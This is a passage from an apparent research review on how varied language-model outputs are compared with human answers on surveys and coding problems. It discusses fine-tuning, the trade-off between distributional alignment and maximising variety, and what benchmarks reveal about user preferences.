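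They tested four small chat models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, on questions from three large social surveys. For three of the four, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9, so those models' answers were clearly less varied than the respondents'. The researchers also compared the models' programs with human solutions to coding problems, using a measure of how similar two programs are in structure instead of exact matches. The ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people did.

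Some of that extra variety may come from mistakes. The human programs had all passed the coding site's checks, while the models' programs apparently only had to be readable as code. The comparison of base and chat models showed that counting unacceptable answers can make a model's useful variety look greater than it is.

The median ratios moved towards 1 from above and below after enough fine-tuning on human answers, on both the surveys and the coding problems. This fits the evidence from Karouzos and colleagues that the effect of supervised fine-tuning depends on the examples. Training a model on answers from many people can restore variety that was lost by training it on the outputs of a few models.

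The choice between matching a population and maximising variety matters most for opinions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) warns that a repetitive model used where people hold diverse values will represent only one part of the range of views. Maximising variety would instead overstate minority views. If 95% of people hold one view and 5% another, a model that gives each half the time makes the minority look as large as the majority. For brainstorming, by contrast, there is no reason to limit variety to what people would produce.

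### Do users want variety?

There is little direct evidence of what users want. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the essayist Gwern Branwen judges diversity and creativity to be among the weakest points of 2024's language models. He argues that developers neglect the problem because benchmarks score each answer separately and so don't penalise mode collapse. The users he describes complain that their favourite model, such as Claude 3, doesn't always top the benchmarks, even on tasks that seem creative. This suggests that benchmarks miss something users value, but it need not be variety. Jain and colleagues' 22 annotators judged whether two answers differed, not whether they would have liked more variety.

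Votes on single replies also can't show whether a model with a higher variety score is better. Chatbot Arena's creative-writing ranking gives Gemma 3 27B 1,348 points and Llama 3.1 8B 1,178, which normally means people would prefer Gemma's reply about 73% of the time. Llama scores higher on NoveltyBench's utility measure, 3.76 to 2.26. Both results can be right because the voters saw one reply from each model, while the NoveltyBench score is based on ten.

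A better test would let people use a repetitive model and a varied one for the same work over several weeks, then compare their satisfaction separately for factual questions, advice and creative tasks. It still wouldn't measure any harm to a group whose members each ask once and are satisfied, but all receive the same suggestion.
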